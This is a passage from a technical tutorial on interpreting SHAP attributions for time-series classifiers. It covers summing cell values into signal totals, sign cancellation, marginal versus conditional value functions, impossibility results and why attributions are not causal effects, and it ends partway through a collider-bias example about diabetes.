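The theorem needs the second condition because it uses the conditional value function. Under the marginal rule, filling in one signal's missing cells never depends on another signal's values, so it is enough for the model to be a sum over signals. A logistic regression on all the cells is such a sum in log-odds but not in probability, because converting the sum to a probability makes every cell's effect depend on the others.

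Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derived exact SHAP values for another simple family, linear autoregressive models. These predict the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones. A reading's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the reading and its replacement. Readings don't interact in these models, so adding their SHAP values over time gives the group value exactly.

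Under the conditional rule, even a model that uses a single cell can produce a gap between a signal's summed cell attributions and its attribution as a whole. Suppose signal A has two cells and signal B has one, all three are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's output is A's first cell. When all three are 1, knowing any one of them raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the cells share the 0.5 increase equally. A's cells sum to 1/3 and B's cell gets 1/6. If A and B are instead treated as whole signals, each receives 1/4.

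The simulations in *groupShapley* varied both conditions. They used ten normally distributed features in three or five groups and compared the two methods on 100 test cases. For linear models, the gap between the methods grew as features in different groups became more correlated. Adding products of two features from different groups did not widen the gap. The formulas above predict this result, because each group contains one of the two features.

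Jullum and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain: for a model with nonlinear functions of such pairs, the gap is large even when all the features are independent. Each function involves one feature from each of two groups, so both methods should divide its interaction in half. The researchers estimated the conditional averages from 1,000 random draws, and sampling error or a coding error may have produced the gap. It should not count as evidence that nonlinearity alone makes the two methods disagree.

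Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely meet their conditions. They see no reason to prefer the sum, which takes longer to compute and does not in general give Shapley values for the groups. With 50 features in five groups, the group formula has more than 10^13 times fewer terms. But group values cannot show when a signal mattered, and an analyst who wants a heat map over time needs cell values anyway. Summing those same cell values to get the totals keeps the two plots consistent. If a decision depends on the sign or rank of a signal's contribution, the analyst can check it by also computing the group values. This takes relatively little computation, since 20 signals form about a million coalitions, while 1,200 cells form about 10^361.

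### Cancellation, signs and absolute values

A's contributions total +0.8 over the first two steps and −0.7 at the third, so its cell sum is +0.1, which looks negligible. The waterfall bar accurately shows this net contribution, but it is a poor guide to how much the classifier's output depends on A.

Taking absolute values before adding gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A now ranks first, whereas B ranked first by signed sum. B had the larger net contribution to this prediction, but A's cells had larger contributions in total when signs are ignored. The absolute sums add up to 1.9, not the 0.5 difference between the output and the base value, so they belong in a bar plot without a base value or an output, never in a waterfall.

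Absolute sums also accumulate noise. Suppose 60 cells of a signal have true SHAP values of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Most of the errors cancel in the signed sum, which will typically be off by about 0.08. The absolute sum will be about 0.48, enough to rank an irrelevant signal above B in the example.

Averaging over many cases adds a second choice about absolute values, which can be taken before or after the averaging. Suppose two more patients both have B at 1 throughout, while signal A reads 1, 1, 0 for the first and 0, 1, 1 for the second. The pattern is complete in the first patient, and A's cell sum is +0.8. It is incomplete in the second, where only a3 has an effect, so A's cell sum is −0.7. Taking the absolute value after averaging the two sums gives 0.05, while taking absolute values before averaging gives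 0.75.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages contributions and takes absolute values, in both orders, to decide which signals or time points to keep. Averaging first gives less weight to inputs whose contributions have mixed signs across the dataset, while taking absolute values first finds the inputs with the largest contributions regardless of sign. SHAP's bar plot takes absolute values before averaging across cases, but each signal's contributions have already been summed over time, so the plot can't undo any cancellation between time steps.

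Averaging over classes can also cancel contributions. *PE-TSFM* (2025), which sorts power converters into four levels of wear, describes averaging SHAP values over all time steps and classes to get one score per signal. Its model outputs probabilities, so a signal's contributions across all classes add up to zero. A signed average would therefore be zero for every signal, or close to zero if the SHAP values are estimated. Such a score can rank signals only if absolute values are taken before combining the classes, and the ranking then also depends on whether they are taken before or after summing over time.

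Evidence about which ranking is more useful is mixed. Zhao and colleagues ranked the cells of forecasting models by signed and by absolute contribution, averaged over many input windows, then deleted the top-ranked cells first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A positive sign meant that a cell reduced the forecast error. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, the signed ranking beat a simpler perturbation method in 24 of 27 runs, while the absolute ranking beat it in only about half. When they instead filled deleted cells with values predicted from the remaining ones, the signed ranking won only three runs and the absolute ranking won 17. Because the better ranking depended on how they filled the deleted cells, the experiment does not support a general preference for either.

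### TimeSHAP's explanations by signal, event and cell

TimeSHAP, Bento and colleagues' method for sequence models, computes some of these totals directly. It can explain a prediction by feature (called a signal here), by event (a time step) or by cell. These explanations differ only in which parts of the input the method switches on and off.

Let X be the input matrix, with a row for each signal and a column for each time step, and let B be a background matrix of the same size in which every row repeats that signal's average over the training data. A list z of ones and zeros records which players are present. D is the matrix with z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same matrix when every player is present. The masked inputs are:

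by signal: D·X + (I − D)·B

by event: X·D + B·(I − D)

by cell: X ⊙ Z + B ⊙ (J − Z)

Multiplying by D on the left keeps or replaces whole rows, and multiplying on the right does the same to whole columns. In the last formula, Z is a full matrix of ones and zeros, J is a matrix of ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching cells. The base value in all three formulas is the model's output for B.

The signal and event explanations are therefore group values. TimeSHAP does not compute a signal's bar by adding up its cell values, so the sum of that signal's row in the cell-level plot may not match the bar. Adding the signal bars to the event bars would count the difference between the output and the base value twice, because each set already accounts for all of it.

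TimeSHAP's cell explanation mixes values for single cells with values for groups of cells, because computing every cell separately would take too long. TimeSHAP first treats the old events that contribute little as one player. It then selects the signals and events whose group values exceed a threshold in magnitude. Each cell where a selected signal and a selected event meet gets its own value. The remaining cells of each selected signal form one player, as do the remaining cells of each selected event, and everything else goes into one last player. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with ten signals and 60 events. Three signals and two events pass the threshold and the 53 oldest events are combined, which leaves 13 players in place of 600 cells.

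The assumption that the most important cells lie where important signals and events meet can fail when contributions cancel. With a threshold of 0.2, signal A would not count as important, because its group value is only −0.1. In a recording with more signals, cell a3 would then share a player with other signals' readings at step 3, and its −0.7 would no longer be attributed to A.

Some methods do the opposite and turn group values into cell values. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses players that each cover several related signals over a stretch of time. To compare the method with others on one map, it spreads each player's value evenly over its cells. This preserves the total, whereas copying the full value into every cell does not. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) corrects that copying error for segments of a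 series with a normalising step. But even spreading also creates detail that the method never measured. Spreading B's group value of +0.6 evenly would put +0.2 on each of b1, b2 and b3, although the classifier ignores two of them.

### Totals by time step and across windows

An analyst who wants to know when the important readings occurred can add up the cells in each column instead of each row. The same interaction then divides along different lines. The pattern has one cell at step 1 and two at step 2:

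| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell sum | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Group value | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

Summing the cell attributions gives step 2 twice the total of step 1. If each time step is treated as a single feature, the two steps get equal attributions, because the pattern fails if either is missing. A peak in a column-sum plot can therefore mean that many signals took part in a pattern at that time step, even if the step was no more necessary than another.

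Contributions from different signals can also cancel when they are summed within a time step. If heart rate contributes +0.5 and breathing rate contributes −0.5, the total is zero, the same as for a step where neither signal contributed.

When a model runs continuously, its input windows can overlap. For example, if a monitor issues a new prediction every minute from the previous ten minutes of data, each reading appears in ten consecutive windows and has a different SHAP value in each. Villani and colleagues proposed adding these values to get one total per reading, a procedure they call event detection. They tried it on a network that predicted household electricity use from windows of ten steps. The totals surged when meters in particular rooms registered activity, and they attributed most jumps in consumption to one meter at a time.

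The total combines a reading's contributions to several predictions, so there is no single base value to start from or single output to end at. Readings near the beginning of the recording also appear in fewer windows. The first reading appears in only one, so its total will tend to be small. Dividing each total by the number of windows that contain the reading would correct this.

Signed totals can also hide a reading that mattered repeatedly. For example, suppose an autoregressive model gives the latest value a weight of +0.5 and the one before it a weight of −0.5. Under the formula for such models, an unusually high reading raises the next prediction and lowers the one after by the same amount, so its total over the two windows is zero. Summing absolute values would reveal the reading's influence but not its direction.

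Some classifiers produce an output at every time step in a sequence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues studied intensive-care patients over 14 days with a model that gives a daily probability of a drug-resistant infection. They adapted TimeSHAP to explain each day's output from the data available up to that day. With 14 outputs, each signal has 105 pairs of output day and input day, but a heat map of signals against days has only 14 cells per signal. Without a note on which outputs the map covers, a bright square on day 3 could refer to that day's prediction or to one made a week later.

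### Colouring a dot that stands for many readings

In a beeswarm of summed values, the stand-in that sets a dot's colour can determine what the plot appears to show. Take the two patients whose readings of A were 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, with cell sums of +0.8 and −0.7:

| Colour shows | Dot at +0.8 | Dot at −0.7 | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 2/3 | 2/3 | A's level makes no difference |
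| Latest reading | 0 (blue) | 1 (red) | High values lower the score |
| First reading | 1 (red) | 0 (blue) | High values raise the score |

The dots are in the same positions as before, and all three descriptions of the classifier are wrong. It raises the score for high readings at steps 1 and 2 but lowers it for a high reading at step 3, and no single summary of A can show both effects.

A compromise is to sum over shorter periods. In *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for models that predict patients' survival from irregular measurements, each player is one feature in one time bin, and its value is the average of the measurements in that bin. A beeswarm row labelled "heart rate, last six hours" can then be coloured by that average, and the reader can see whether recent high values and earlier ones had contributions of opposite sign. Each feature needs a row for every bin, and averaging can still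 hide a brief spike, so the bin length should suit the patterns the classifier is likely to use.

When no short summary fits, it is often better to leave the dots in one colour. The analyst can then plot the readings and cell values of a few patients over time, which preserves the link between a signal's level and its contribution.

### What the caption needs to state

A caption should first identify the output by its class, its scale and, if the model makes more than one prediction, the time of the prediction. It should give the base value and describe the background data and the value function. It should also specify whether the players were cells, time bins or whole signals, since the axis labels look the same in every case.

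When a plot shows SHAP values summed over time steps, the caption should give the number of steps and the length of each. If the analyst averaged the values instead, the bars no longer sum to the difference between the model's output and the base value. The caption should also note whether recordings differ in length, because longer recordings have more values to sum, and padding in shorter ones can receive nonzero SHAP values if it differs from the background data.

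The caption should state whether absolute values were taken before or after summing, for example "summed over time with signs, then averaged in absolute value over 500 patients". A beeswarm caption should also name the reading or summary that sets the colour of the points.

*Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (2026), which classifies frailty from the outlines of people walking, shows how to state such limits. Its captions give the number of features used in each round of testing, and it interprets the size of a contribution only within one classifier's output scale.

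For a waterfall of the two-signal case, a sufficient caption might read:

The bars show the contributions that take one patient's log-odds of getting worse from a base value of −2.0 (the output for a reference case with every reading at 0) to −1.5. Each bar is the signed sum of one signal's marginal SHAP values over three hourly readings. Signal A's +0.1 combines +0.8 from the first two readings with −0.7 from the third. If each signal is instead treated as a single input, A contributes −0.1 and B contributes +0.6.

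## What a SHAP value says about the model's own behaviour

If a waterfall plot gives one heart-rate reading a contribution of +0.4, replacing that reading with a normal one and running the classifier again often won't lower the output by 0.4. This is true even though a SHAP value computed with the marginal value function is an average over such replacements.

### The case for reading SHAP values as experiments

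Janzing and colleagues make the best argument that marginal SHAP values measure causal effects on the model's output, building on their point that a model's inputs cause its output. In causal inference, E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y after someone sets X to x, rather than the average in cases where X happened to be x. Setting some of the classifier's inputs doesn't affect the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. The average output after setting the inputs in a coalition S, E[output | do(inputs in S = x)], is therefore exactly the marginal v(S). Each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) compares two experiments on the model, and a marginal SHAP value is a weighted average of these differences. SHAP's documentation gives the same interpretation, and Janzing and colleagues note that the package changed its algorithm for tree models accordingly.

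If the classifier's output never depends on an input, that input cannot change the marginal v, so its marginal SHAP value is exactly zero. A nonzero marginal SHAP value that is not just sampling error therefore means that the output depends on that input for at least some input values.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two value functions on linear models, using an input's coefficient times its difference from its average as the benchmark for its true contribution. In one test, they drew four features at random from 561 that describe smartphone motion recordings, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal values were closer to the benchmark. This was expected because, for a linear model, the benchmark is the marginal SHAP value, so any difference between them comes from estimation error. The test shows how much conditional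 values can differ from contributions calculated from a model's coefficients, but the case for the marginal rule depends on the argument about interventions.

### One bar, many changes

In the two-signal example, resetting cell a1 lowers the log-odds by 1.2, three times the length of its bar. No single experiment on a1 changes the output by the 0.4 shown in the plot, because the change is always either 1.2 or zero. Resetting a1, a2 and b2 one at a time, and restoring each before the next, lowers the log-odds by 1.2 each time. These drops total 3.6, although the whole pattern adds only 1.2. SHAP values avoid this overcounting by dividing the 1.2 among the three cells, so none of their bars shows how much a reset will change the output.

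Redundant readings cause the opposite error, where a SHAP value overstates the effect of changing one reading. Suppose a classifier adds 1.2 to the log-odds if either a1 or a2 is up. When both are up, each has a SHAP value of +0.6. A doctor who corrected one faulty reading might expect the log-odds to fall by 0.6, but they would not change, because the other reading still triggers the rule.

Two inputs can also have bars of the same size when the output is much more sensitive to one than to the other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Every input then receives the same SHAP value, whatever its own value is. If there are two inputs, 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets a SHAP value of 0.5. Raising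 the first input by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the output, while raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.1.

Even the sign is an unreliable guide to direction. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, use the function g = x₁ − x₂², with independent inputs and x₂ = 4. Because g is a sum of separate functions, the SHAP value of x₂ is its own term minus the average of that term:

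−4² − (average of −x₂²) = −16 + average of x₂²

If the background values of x₂ are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and the SHAP value at x₂ = 4 is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The model's slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both cases, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output.

Both SHAP values are correct as comparisons, because at x₂ = 4 the term is below its average over the narrow range and above its average over the wide one. Vo and colleagues consider people who act on such values, for instance to lower an insurance quote. A customer who saw +12 might reduce x₂ from 4 to 3, but this would raise the quote by 7.

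### Two readings that move together

The choice of value function matters a great deal when consecutive readings are similar, as they are in most recordings.

Suppose a model outputs the later of two successive readings. The readings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both readings equal 2, the base value is 0 and the output is 2. The marginal rule gives 0 to the earlier reading and 2 to the later one, which matches the model's formula.

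Under the conditional rule, the earlier reading is informative about the output even though the model does not use it. Knowing only that the earlier reading equals 2 raises the expected output to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because another high reading usually follows a high one.

| Order of arrival | Earlier reading adds | Later reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, then later | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Later, then earlier | 0 | 2.0 |
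| Average (SHAP value) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The earlier reading's SHAP value of 0.9 reflects how much someone could infer about the output from that reading before seeing the later one. It is not an effect on the model, because changing the earlier reading to any other number leaves the output at 2.

The model uses only the later reading. If that reading is 0, which is exactly average, and the earlier one is 2, the output equals the base value, but a waterfall of the conditional values still shows +0.9 for the earlier reading and −0.9 for the later one. In a long recording, the conditional rule can spread credit over many readings that the classifier ignores, so a heat map over time may show a wide band where the classifier uses a single step.

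A nonzero SHAP value for a reading the model doesn't use seems to contradict Shapley's theorem, which requires a value of zero for a player who contributes nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this requirement applies to v, not to the model f. Under the conditional rule, an unused reading does change v because it carries information about the readings the model uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

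*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right rule depends on the purpose. It recommends marginal values for explaining a loan rejection, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about one fitted model, so the paper suggests spreading credit over correlated genes, as the conditional rule does.

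They tested the loan case with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. For a model that is linear in log-odds, this follows algebraically because the marginal SHAP value is exactly the drop from setting the feature to its average. The result does not carry over to a classifier with interactions, where a1's bar is 0.4 but the drop is 1.2.

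For the biological case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because dropped genes could still receive credit through the genes the model kept. But marginal values did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. An analyst who wants credit to follow the correlations in the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

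Conditional SHAP values can also reveal a model's indirect reliance on a feature. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index (BMI). BMI had a marginal SHAP value of zero but a nonzero conditional one, because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Conditional values could also flag a model that tracks a protected characteristic through proxies, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can find proxies too.

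Kumar and colleagues are less willing to accept either rule. They object to the conditional rule because its results depend on which variables the analyst lists as inputs. Suppose a model has inputs A and B, and the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B. A originally comes first in half of the orders. With C added, it comes first in only a third, and in the rest B or C has already supplied the same information. A's SHAP value can therefore change even though the predictions have not. Under the marginal rule, adding a copy that the model never uses changes nothing. A recording contains many near-copies, and doubling the sampling rate adds more.

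### Impossible sequences

Kumar and colleagues object that the marginal rule runs the model on inputs that could not occur. In their example, a model's third input is the product of the first two. Filling in the third from another case almost always breaks that relationship, and the model was not trained on such inputs. A hospital recording that includes both heart rate and the time between beats has the same problem, because the marginal rule can combine one patient's heart rate with another patient's beat intervals.

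The marginal rule produces unrealistic sequences even without such a strict relationship. In the example of two successive readings, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.45. When the rule keeps the later reading at 2 and fills in the earlier one from the background data, about 75% of the resulting pairs differ by more than three times that amount, compared with only about 0.3% of real pairs.

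The model that copies the later reading is unaffected, since it ignores the earlier one. But suppose another model also adds 10 to its output whenever the later reading is more than 1.5 above the earlier one. A jump that large occurs in only about 0.04% of real pairs, so the two models agree on practically all real data, including the case where both readings are 2. Their SHAP values are nevertheless very different under the marginal rule:

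| Model | Value function | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reading only | Marginal | 0 | +2.00 |
| Later reading only | Conditional | +0.90 | +1.10 |
| With the jump rule | Marginal | −3.46 | +5.45 |
| With the jump rule | Conditional | +0.89 | +1.10 |

The −3.46 accurately describes the second model's behaviour. Replacing the earlier reading with a typical background value would trigger the jump rule in most cases, so a high earlier reading does keep the output down. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model handles a loose sensor, but the two large bars would mislead a doctor who wants to understand an ordinary prediction.

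People can also exploit the same weakness deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration by Slack and others in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the resulting explanations make the model look fair.

The marginal rule is still the better choice for explaining what the classifier does when someone changes its inputs, because conditional values can be nonzero for readings that have no effect on the output. But an analyst who uses the marginal rule should look at some of the filled-in sequences before trusting the bars. If the two rules give very different bars, dependence between readings is affecting the explanation.

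### What Bilodeau's theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved a general limit on what a contribution can reveal. They asked whether someone who sees only an input's attribution can tell which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling as the input rises. The theorem has three conditions:

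1. The attribution method is complete, which is another word for additive, and linear. Linear means that, if the model is a sum of one function per input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
2. The input can vary continuously around its value in the case, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
3. The possible models include ones that have either behaviour near the case and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

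Now take any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the attribution alone. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models with one behaviour, and its sensitivity the lowest probability over all the models with the other. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

Vo and colleagues' function illustrates the proof. Suppose the background values of x₂ still range from 2 to 5 and the term −x₂² is unchanged between 3 and 5, so its slope at 4 is still −8. Lowering the term by an average of 12 between 2 and 3, where a third of the background data lie, reduces the base value by 4 and raises the SHAP value of x₂ from −3 to +1. Changing the curve between 2 and 3 by other amounts can produce any SHAP value without altering the model's behaviour near the case.

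Marginal SHAP values are complete and linear, but conditional SHAP values are not linear when readings are correlated. In the example above, the earlier reading received 0.9 although its part of the model was zero. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover conditional values, but they can still fail in the same way. With a single input the two rules are identical, so the trick with the distant part of the curve works on both.

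Trained classifiers may not behave like the worst case described by a theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable background data, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

The other is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks, chose 20 test cases, and moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tested how well SHAP values predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. In almost every test, SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but were no better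 on the images.

The image results are weak evidence against SHAP, because the software estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels, while the test changed single pixels. None of the eight datasets was a time series, but the tabular ones are closer to the case of a classifier with a few summed signals, and SHAP's failure on them is harder to dismiss.

Some conclusions remain valid under the theorem. A SHAP value is still an exact comparison with the background data. If the model is linear, dividing the SHAP value by the input's distance from its average gives the slope. An analyst who knows from other sources that the output never falls as the input rises can also determine the direction of the relationship without any attribution.

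Enouen and Liu go further and identify exactly when SHAP values are enough. They treat an input's SHAP value as a curve over all possible cases, computed with the conditional rule, and prove that these curves are enough to answer every question about a set of models only if the models have no interactions between inputs. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which concerns a single point on such a curve. Enouen and Liu also suggest a practical test, in which the analyst trains an additive model (a sum of one curve per input) on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP values can generally be trusted. If it falls short, they probably leave out something important. Enouen and Liu found a large gap between the two models when classifying photographs of birds. A time-series classifier that relies on shapes is likely to show one too, because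 a shape depends on several readings at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that adding up a score for each feature fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. For the pattern in the two-signal example, no fixed scores for a1, a2 and b2 can add up to the right answer for every combination of the three, but a single score for the complete trio can give it.

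### When the contribution is zero

An input the model does not use has a marginal SHAP value of zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) stresses that an input the model does use can also have a value of zero, because its contributions to different coalitions can have opposite signs and cancel.

For example, suppose a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds of deterioration if a patient's heart is fast at rest but subtracts 1 if it is fast while the patient is moving. Movement with a normal heart rate has no effect. For a moving patient with a fast heart rate, compared with a resting patient whose heart rate is normal, the four coalitions are:

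| Inputs present | Change in log-odds from base value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Fast heart rate | +1 |
| Movement | 0 |
| Both | −1 |

Heart rate raises the log-odds by 1 if it is added before movement and lowers them by 1 if it is added after, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. Movement's SHAP value is −1. A waterfall plot would show no bar for heart rate, yet resetting heart rate to normal raises the log-odds by 1.

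Raskutti and colleagues do not suggest that such exact cancellation is common, and they know of no evidence that it is. A more ordinary source of zeros, as in the earlier cosine example, is an input for which the model's response equals its average response. In a linear model, any input at its average value gets zero, however large its coefficient.

An input can also be "unused" in three senses, which Raskutti and colleagues distinguish. The model may ignore it everywhere, ignore it near the present case, or have zero slope with respect to it at a single point. Ignoring an input everywhere implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. For example, a classifier could ignore small changes in heart rate around 70 beats per minute and respond sharply above 120, so a zero SHAP value for a patient at 70 would not show how the classifier behaves above 120.

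*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can also rank features wrongly, giving exactly zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a nonzero value to one that is irrelevant. These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often an analyst will meet such a case.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of this mistake in practice. In an analysis of cancer trials, Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Dropping the criterion and recalculating would have tested that directly. Near-zero values across many varied cases are better evidence of no effect than a single one, since the changes would have to cancel each time. If the software samples orders of arrival, it has already computed the individual changes, and their spread would show the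 +1 and −1 that cancelled in the missing heart-rate bar.

### Changing the input and running the model again

The most direct way to learn how the output responds to a change is to make the change. For the two-signal case, whose log-odds are −1.5, a few runs are enough:

| Cells reset to 0 | New log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| b2 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| a1 and b2 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
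| a3 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| a1 and a3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The joint resets reveal interactions. If a1 and b2 acted separately, resetting both would lower the log-odds by 2.4. The drop is only 1.2, so they interact. For a1 and a3, the separate changes of −1.2 and +0.7 add up to the joint change of −0.5, so there is no sign of an interaction.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs a check needs if the analyst has no particular change in mind. They assume a limit L on how steeply the output can change. To detect whether an input can move the output by at least ε when it varies over a range δ, the analyst tries n random values. The test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

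1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs, and at the same rate the 60 readings of one signal would need about 10²⁴ runs.

Blind search is therefore impractical for a whole recording, so the analyst has to ask a specific question, such as "What if this patient's heart rate had been ten beats per minute lower throughout the last hour?" Answering it takes one run of the classifier. Resetting a single cell can create the same impossible jumps as the marginal rule, whereas shifting a whole stretch, or substituting one from a similar patient, keeps the sequence closer to the training data. The answer depends on the edit, so the analyst should report the edit along with the new output.

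Vo and colleagues recommend giving people one specific altered input and the model's output for it, instead of attributions. They show that someone who accepts the suggestion only when they consider the improvement worth the change cannot end up worse off by their own judgement, a guarantee that SHAP values do not provide.

Interaction values extend SHAP to pairs or larger sets of inputs. A pair's interaction value is commonly defined as the average result of the joint-reset comparison across all coalitions of the other inputs. For a1 and a2, the comparison gives 1.2 when b2 is present and 0 when it is absent. Since b2 is present half the time, their interaction value is 0.6. The value is also 0.6 for a1 with b2 and for a2 with b2.

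These values correctly show that the three cells work together, which their separate bars of +0.4 cannot show. But they suggest three pairwise effects, when the classifier has only one effect, which needs all three cells. Enouen and Liu prove a matching limit for Faith-SHAP, a method that assigns values to sets of up to k inputs. It fully explains only models with no interactions among more than k inputs.

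Including sets of three would solve the problem here, but 1,200 cells form about 287 million of them. If each of the 20 whole signals is one player, there are only 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, few enough to compute for an important case.

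## Why a SHAP value is not a causal effect in the world

A doctor who understood the classifier completely still couldn't tell from it whether slowing a patient's heart would help. The classifier learned which measurements tend to accompany deterioration, and a measurement can accompany deterioration without contributing to it.

In do-notation, the doctor's question concerns the outcome Y instead of the classifier's output. The effect of changing a quantity X from x′ to x is

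E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x′)]

Raskutti and colleagues call X causally irrelevant if setting it to different values does not change the outcome's distribution. A model can depend on a causally irrelevant input or ignore a relevant one. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions.

### How prediction and causation come apart

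Confounding occurs when a common cause drives both an input and the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) gives the example of the season, which affects both the temperature and how full hotels are. A classifier that receives only daily temperatures can learn to predict busy nights from warm days. Warm days will then have positive SHAP values, even though raising the temperature in winter would not fill the hotels.

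Inputs are redundant when they carry the same information about the outcome. A finger sensor and an electrocardiogram both record heart rate, and a classifier may do equally well with either one. How much it relies on each can depend on chance differences in training. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) found that removing a variable with a high Shapley value may not make predictions worse, while removing one with a low value can.

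Redundancy can also hide a real cause. Suppose a drug harms patients only by lowering their blood pressure. Once the classifier has the blood-pressure readings, the drug record adds nothing. A good classifier can therefore ignore the record, giving it a marginal SHAP value of zero, even though stopping the drug would help patients. Heskes and colleagues object to marginal SHAP values because these values capture only an input's direct effect on the output, and so leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other inputs.

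In reverse causation, the outcome causes the input. Suppose a patient catches an infection on Monday, has a fever on Tuesday and tests positive on Wednesday. If a classifier predicts Wednesday's result, Tuesday's temperature may have a large positive SHAP value. Paracetamol would lower the temperature and the classifier's output, but the patient would still have the infection.

Collider bias is harder to spot. A collider is a variable with at least two causes, such as an alarm that sounds at step 3 if the patient's oxygen has dropped or a sensor has come loose. Across all patients, loose sensors are unrelated to oxygen levels. Among patients whose alarm is sounding, a real drop is less likely when the sensor is loose, because the loose sensor already explains the alarm. A classifier that receives both the alarm and the state of the sensor will learn to lower its estimate of danger when the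 alarm is sounding and the sensor is loose. Someone who read its SHAP values as causal effects might wrongly conclude that loosening sensors protects patients.

### A big breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a case of collider bias with two inputs. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The blood glucose reading is

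glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this simulated population, 15% have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Intake and diabetes are independent, so breakfast neither causes nor prevents the disease. Both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

Suppose the reading is 125. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of diabetes as

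0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 105) − 1.73

where −1.73 is the log-odds of the 15% starting rate. At a fixed reading, each extra unit of carbohydrate lowers the log-odds by 0.16.

| Carbohydrate intake | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 | 95.5% |
| 40 | 101 | 141 | 46.6% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 3.4% |
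| 100 | 125 | 165 | 0.006% |

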